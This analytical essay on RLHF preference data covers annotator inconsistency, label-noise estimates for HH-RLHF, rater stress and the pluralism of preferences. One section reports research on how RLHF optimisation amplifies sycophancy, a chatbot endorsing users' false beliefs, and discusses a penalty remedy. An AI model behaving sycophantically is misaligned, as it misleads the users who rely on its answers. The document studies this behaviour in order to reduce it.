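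In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt and reply were identical both times. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of these as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as artefacts and 2% as genuine but unsettled preferences. These percentages describe only answers that had changed by 15 points or more, not all feedback. The classification also relied on content, so a large change counted as a non-attitude on a greeting but as a constructed preference on a controversial question. One person gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second, though a lapse could have produced the same scores.

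The wording test used seven pairs of similar PluriHarms prompts. One researcher judged three pairs to be equivalent. For those, a person's two scores differed by at most 15 points in 71% of cases, but by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful, and 8% of answers reversed the intended order by more than 15 points.

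We can't treat any of these figures as error rates for comparisons, because a rater who scores every reply more harshly on Tuesday than on Monday will fail a repeat test but may still choose the same reply from every pair on both days.

### Removing the less consistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues find that filtering out annotators with above-median inconsistency, which removes half of them, reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. The filter would raise the mean rating by only about 6.6 points. The shift of about 13 points that they report is the gap between the mean ratings of the two halves, and the overall mean lies midway between them.

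The researchers simulated verdicts by repeatedly drawing panels of five annotators and recording whether most of them rated a prompt above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half on 11. The appendix doesn't show how these counts produce 18.6%, which would fit 17 changes among about 91 prompts or all 28 changes among about 150. Panels from a randomly chosen half would also change some verdicts, mainly on prompts that split opinion evenly, so chance may account for part of the effect.

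A more serious weakness is that the measure of inconsistency doesn't use repeated questions. It takes the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divides it by the variance expected if the same ratings were grouped at random. But prompts within a theme can differ in how harmful they are. Suppose a theme contains six prompts of increasing severity. A strict annotator rates all six at 100, while a lenient one rates the three mildest at 0 and the three worst at 100. Both apply a fixed standard, but the strict annotator's ratio is zero and the lenient annotator's is at least one, the value expected from random grouping.

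This could partly explain why the less consistent annotators were also more lenient (inconsistency and average harm rating had a correlation of −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues take that correlation as evidence that inconsistent ratings tend to be skewed in one direction. It could also mean that the filter removes a point of view along with the errors. The direction of the correlation depends on the mix of prompts, because the strict annotator would look inconsistent instead if a theme's prompts were mostly mild.

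Removing annotators is also an imprecise remedy, because in the researchers' statistical model the theme accounts for about half of the variation in the ratio and the individual annotator for about a ninth. Age, politics, education and personality predict almost none of it. Some themes apparently produce more varied ratings from nearly everyone, which suggests examining the questions before removing annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether any such filter improves a reward model.

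They recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, as a cheaper and more direct check. If five annotators each judge 2,000 items at 50 cents per item, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to the $5,000 cost and gives 100 repeats per person. They consider 15 to 20 repeats enough to estimate one person's consistency.

### The 39% estimate for HH-RLHF

Pan and colleagues estimated how many labels are wrong in five public datasets. One was HH-RLHF, in which annotators working for Anthropic chose between chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness. The researchers used Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a trained model confidently predicts a different one. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 labels in HH-RLHF, or 38.97%.

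The method assumes that similar replies deserve similar scores, and it evaluates each reply on its own. But a reply's label in HH-RLHF depends on the reply it was compared with. A good reply that lost to a better one is labeled "rejected", which looks like a mistake next to similar replies that won.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose annotators never err and each pair is drawn at random from one pool of replies. A reply better than 70% of the pool then wins 70% of its comparisons, so even a model that knows the reply's exact quality will wrongly predict "chosen" 30% of the time. Averaged over the whole pool, the best possible model disagrees with 25% of the labels, although all of them are correct. Cleanlab would flag fewer because it counts only confident disagreements. But two replies to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality, which pushes the rate of disagreement towards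 50%. An estimate of 39% is therefore possible even if every label is correct.

The estimates for the other datasets fit this explanation. They range from 1.4% to 6.1% for three datasets that give each reply its own score or severity level. The estimate is 47.8% for SHP, which is a set of comparisons like HH-RLHF.

The noise estimates are a poor guide to how much a learner can get from each dataset. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them all on the same pairs, labelled by a stronger reward model. The model trained on SHP, whose estimated noise is 48%, agreed with those labels 78% of the time. If random errors had really reversed 48% of SHP's labels, 10,000 comparisons would contain about as much information as 20 correct ones. The model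 trained on HH-RLHF agreed 74% of the time. The one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, whose estimated noise is only 1.4%, agreed 75% of the time, partly because that dataset concentrates on safety and the test did not.

Other audits of HH-RLHF define error more narrowly. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) instructs its evaluator to flag a label only if the chosen reply is fundamentally inferior, and not to flag pairs where the replies are about equally good. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) describes a cleaned version of the dataset that omits 2,368 "vague" training pairs, about 3% of the total, because people could hardly tell the replies apart.

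*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) criticises the dataset for a different fault, failing to define harmlessness. This was partly deliberate. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that Anthropic's researchers mostly let the workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Two careful annotators could therefore give opposite answers to the same question, and a count of label errors would treat at least one of the answers as an error.

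Sometimes the apparent error rate suggests that people were judging by another standard. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human comparisons of simulated robot behaviour contradicted the programmed reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another. The paper calls this noise, but random choices would contradict the reward only half the time. Unless the samples were very small, people were probably favouring something that the programmed reward left out.

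### Strain that annotators share

Working conditions could also shift many annotators' preferences in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who work under sustained stress come to prefer replies with immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation. Unlike fatigue, which makes answers less reliable, such stress could change what annotators favour while leaving their answers just as consistent.

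Suppose annotators give 20% of the answers under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating reply. In an evenly matched pair, that reply's share of the answers rises by 3 points (20% of 15), from 50% to 53%. Collecting more answers under the same conditions would make the 53% estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

Shared conditions also make annotators' answers less independent. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and their answers have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their average is only as precise as that of about 48 independent people. This makes the 3-point shift harder to detect but does not reduce it. Checking whether annotators agree would not reveal the shift, since strained annotators would tend to agree.

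All of this is a hypothesis, and the numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that strain has affected people who compare chatbot replies. The evidence of psychological harm comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers, who see violent and abusive material. Some of them may also compare replies, but public records do not show how many do.

The hypothesis makes testable predictions. The most direct is that annotators prefer validating replies more strongly as they see more distressing content, but only companies with records of individual annotators can check this. Another is that affected chatbots will be unusually validating when users write about grief or loneliness, but not when they ask for facts. However, a chatbot deliberately designed to comfort people could show the same pattern.

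The planned pilot study would give 200 prompts to three successive versions of Tülu 3 8B, an openly available language model, only to test whether the proposed measures of validation work. It cannot show whether human strain matters, because GPT-4o, rather than people, rated the new comparisons used to train that model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose a far more informative controlled experiment, which would compare people's choices under neutral and stressful conditions, with an ethical review to protect participants.

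### How optimisation magnifies a small bias

A shift from 50% to 53% matters because of what happens after the reward model learns it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 53% share corresponds to a utility gap of 0.12. RLHF then trains the chatbot to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result multiplies the original probability of every reply by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. For two kinds of reply that are otherwise equally good, this gives:

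new odds = original odds × e^(0.12/λ)

| Penalty λ | Odds multiplied by | Validating replies, if 10% at first | Validating replies, if 50% at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 11% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 27% | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 55% | 92% |

A preference that shows up in only three extra answers out of a hundred can therefore dominate a chatbot's behaviour. In practice, training often stops well before this ideal result. Pan and colleagues, for example, set the penalty at 0.001 but trained for only 20 steps. The formula magnifies genuine preferences in the same way, so a penalty strong enough to limit the bias also limits the improvement.

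One-sided errors in feedback data are much more dangerous than random mistakes, because they teach a model a preference where it should have none. Random mistakes weaken the training signal towards the better reply without changing its direction.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. They prove that optimisation makes sycophancy more common exactly when agreement is positively correlated with e^(reward/λ) among the original model's replies to users with false beliefs. Under light optimisation, this means that replies that agree have a higher average reward than replies that correct the user.

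Heavy optimisation favours the replies with the highest rewards. A few extremely high rewards for replies that agree with the user can therefore increase sycophancy, even if such replies receive lower rewards on average, so a reward model that looks safe in a mild test may fail under stronger training. How much sycophancy changes also depends on the original model. If that model almost always corrects a particular false belief, optimisation has few agreeing replies to favour.

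The same reasoning applies when a program generates many replies and shows the user the one with the highest reward, without further training. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that rewards were often higher for agreement, and that this changed behaviour in every configuration they considered. Their remedy subtracts a penalty for agreement, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its original level. This remedy works only for biases that someone has already identified and can measure, which excludes strain among annotators, for example.

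### Stable values, or answers formed on the spot

A bias is a departure from what people really prefer, so measuring one requires some view of how their answers relate to their preferences. The traditional view is that people have stable values and report them imperfectly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a person with a fixed utility function who has limited time and can't always tell similar options apart, so most errors occur on close pairs. The repeated kidney choices fit that description well. If this view is right, the remedy is to collect more answers and model the errors better.

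The rival view is that people often form an answer only when asked. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this view through sixty years of research. In 1964 Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political questions months apart gave essentially random answers on some issues. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people may choose A over B but rate B higher when they judge each separately. People also respond differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% mortality rate. No single utility function can explain preferences that reverse when the form of the question changes.

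A defender of the traditional view can reply that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry model describes well. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the answers vary because the person is weighing real considerations. They object when the person has no preference to measure, or when the answers depend on the wording or order of presentation, because a reward model should not learn those effects. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences between clearly better and clearly worse replies, so the dispute is mostly about questions of value, such as whether a reply is harmful or politically neutral.

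An experiment could separate the two accounts. If rewording only adds noise, as many people's ratings should rise as fall, but if people build their answers from the wording, one version should get systematically higher ratings. The PluriHarms test measured how far people's ratings moved between equivalent prompts but did not report whether they moved in the same direction, so its results can't separate the two accounts.

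Fitting a utility function doesn't show whether people's choices come from stable utilities either. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry fit finds the utilities that best match the choice probabilities in the data, with frequently compared pairs counting more, even if no stable utilities produced those choices. In one simulation, they altered a set of choice probabilities so that no utility function could reproduce them, while keeping the best-fitting utilities the same. After about 131,000 comparisons, the learner came close to those utilities with both the original and the altered data. Its predicted probabilities were wrong by an average of 2.8 percentage points with the original data and 6.6 with the altered data.

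The learned utilities therefore look equally plausible in both cases, and the problem shows only in the predictions. It is hard to notice in practice because most datasets have one answer per pair, which doesn't reveal the true choice probabilities. A well-fitted reward model is good evidence of how people answered the questions they were given, but much weaker evidence that they would endorse the same values if asked in another way.

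### When disagreement is worth keeping

Even if each person's values are stable, they differ from person to person. *PluriHarms* (2026), the paper that introduced the harm ratings, describes disagreement about harm as systematic and warns that aligning AI with consensus alone has limits. Coyne argues that whether disagreement counts as error depends on what the annotators are there to do.

| Purpose of the annotators | What disagreement means | How to combine the answers |
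|---|---|---|
| Apply the designers' own judgement to new cases | Error | Majority answer |
| Provide evidence about a fact | Mostly error | Majority answer |
| Provide evidence about a community's views | Part of what the designers want to know | Share of people on each side |
| Decide on behalf of the public | Legitimate difference | Whatever procedure is fair |

OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants for labelling work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. For that purpose, it makes sense to treat disagreement with the researchers as a fault. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites an early project on summaries in which researchers and annotators agreed on about 77% of judgements. The remaining judgements would count mostly as error if the aim was to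 copy the researchers, but they might be the most useful ones in the dataset if the aim was to learn what readers like.

Coyne's main worry is that companies mix these purposes. If a company screens annotators for agreement with its staff and then presents the result as the public's values, it appears to hand responsibility to the public but keeps it. Coyne recommends splitting the work into separate questions, each with its own annotators and way of combining answers. Experts could then judge factual accuracy, and a representative sample could decide what counts as offensive.

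Keeping disagreement in the data is not enough if a single utility function has to represent everyone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common kinds of reader, whose answers follow the Bradley–Terry model.

| Summary | Utility for reader 1 | Utility for reader 2 | Utility for reader 3 | Average utility |
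|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average utility, yet a program that fits one utility function to everyone's answers ranks them first. Against a long summary, the medium one wins 5% of the time with reader 1, who strongly prefers long summaries, and 73% of the time with each of the other two readers, who mildly prefer the medium one. Reader 1's preference is stronger, but it doesn't lower the win rate enough to offset the other two, so the medium summary wins 50.3% of the time overall. It also wins 50.3% of the time against a short summary. More answers would confirm the wrong ranking, and a better model of mistakes would not help, because the readers made no mistakes beyond those the model already expects.

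Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the average utility from anonymous comparisons. Knowing which answers came from the same person helps somewhat, even with only two answers per person. It would also help to separate disagreement from error. If annotators contradict one another but each gives the same answer when asked again, they probably hold different views or understand the question differently, and a short interview could show which. If they also contradict themselves, part of the apparent disagreement is noise.
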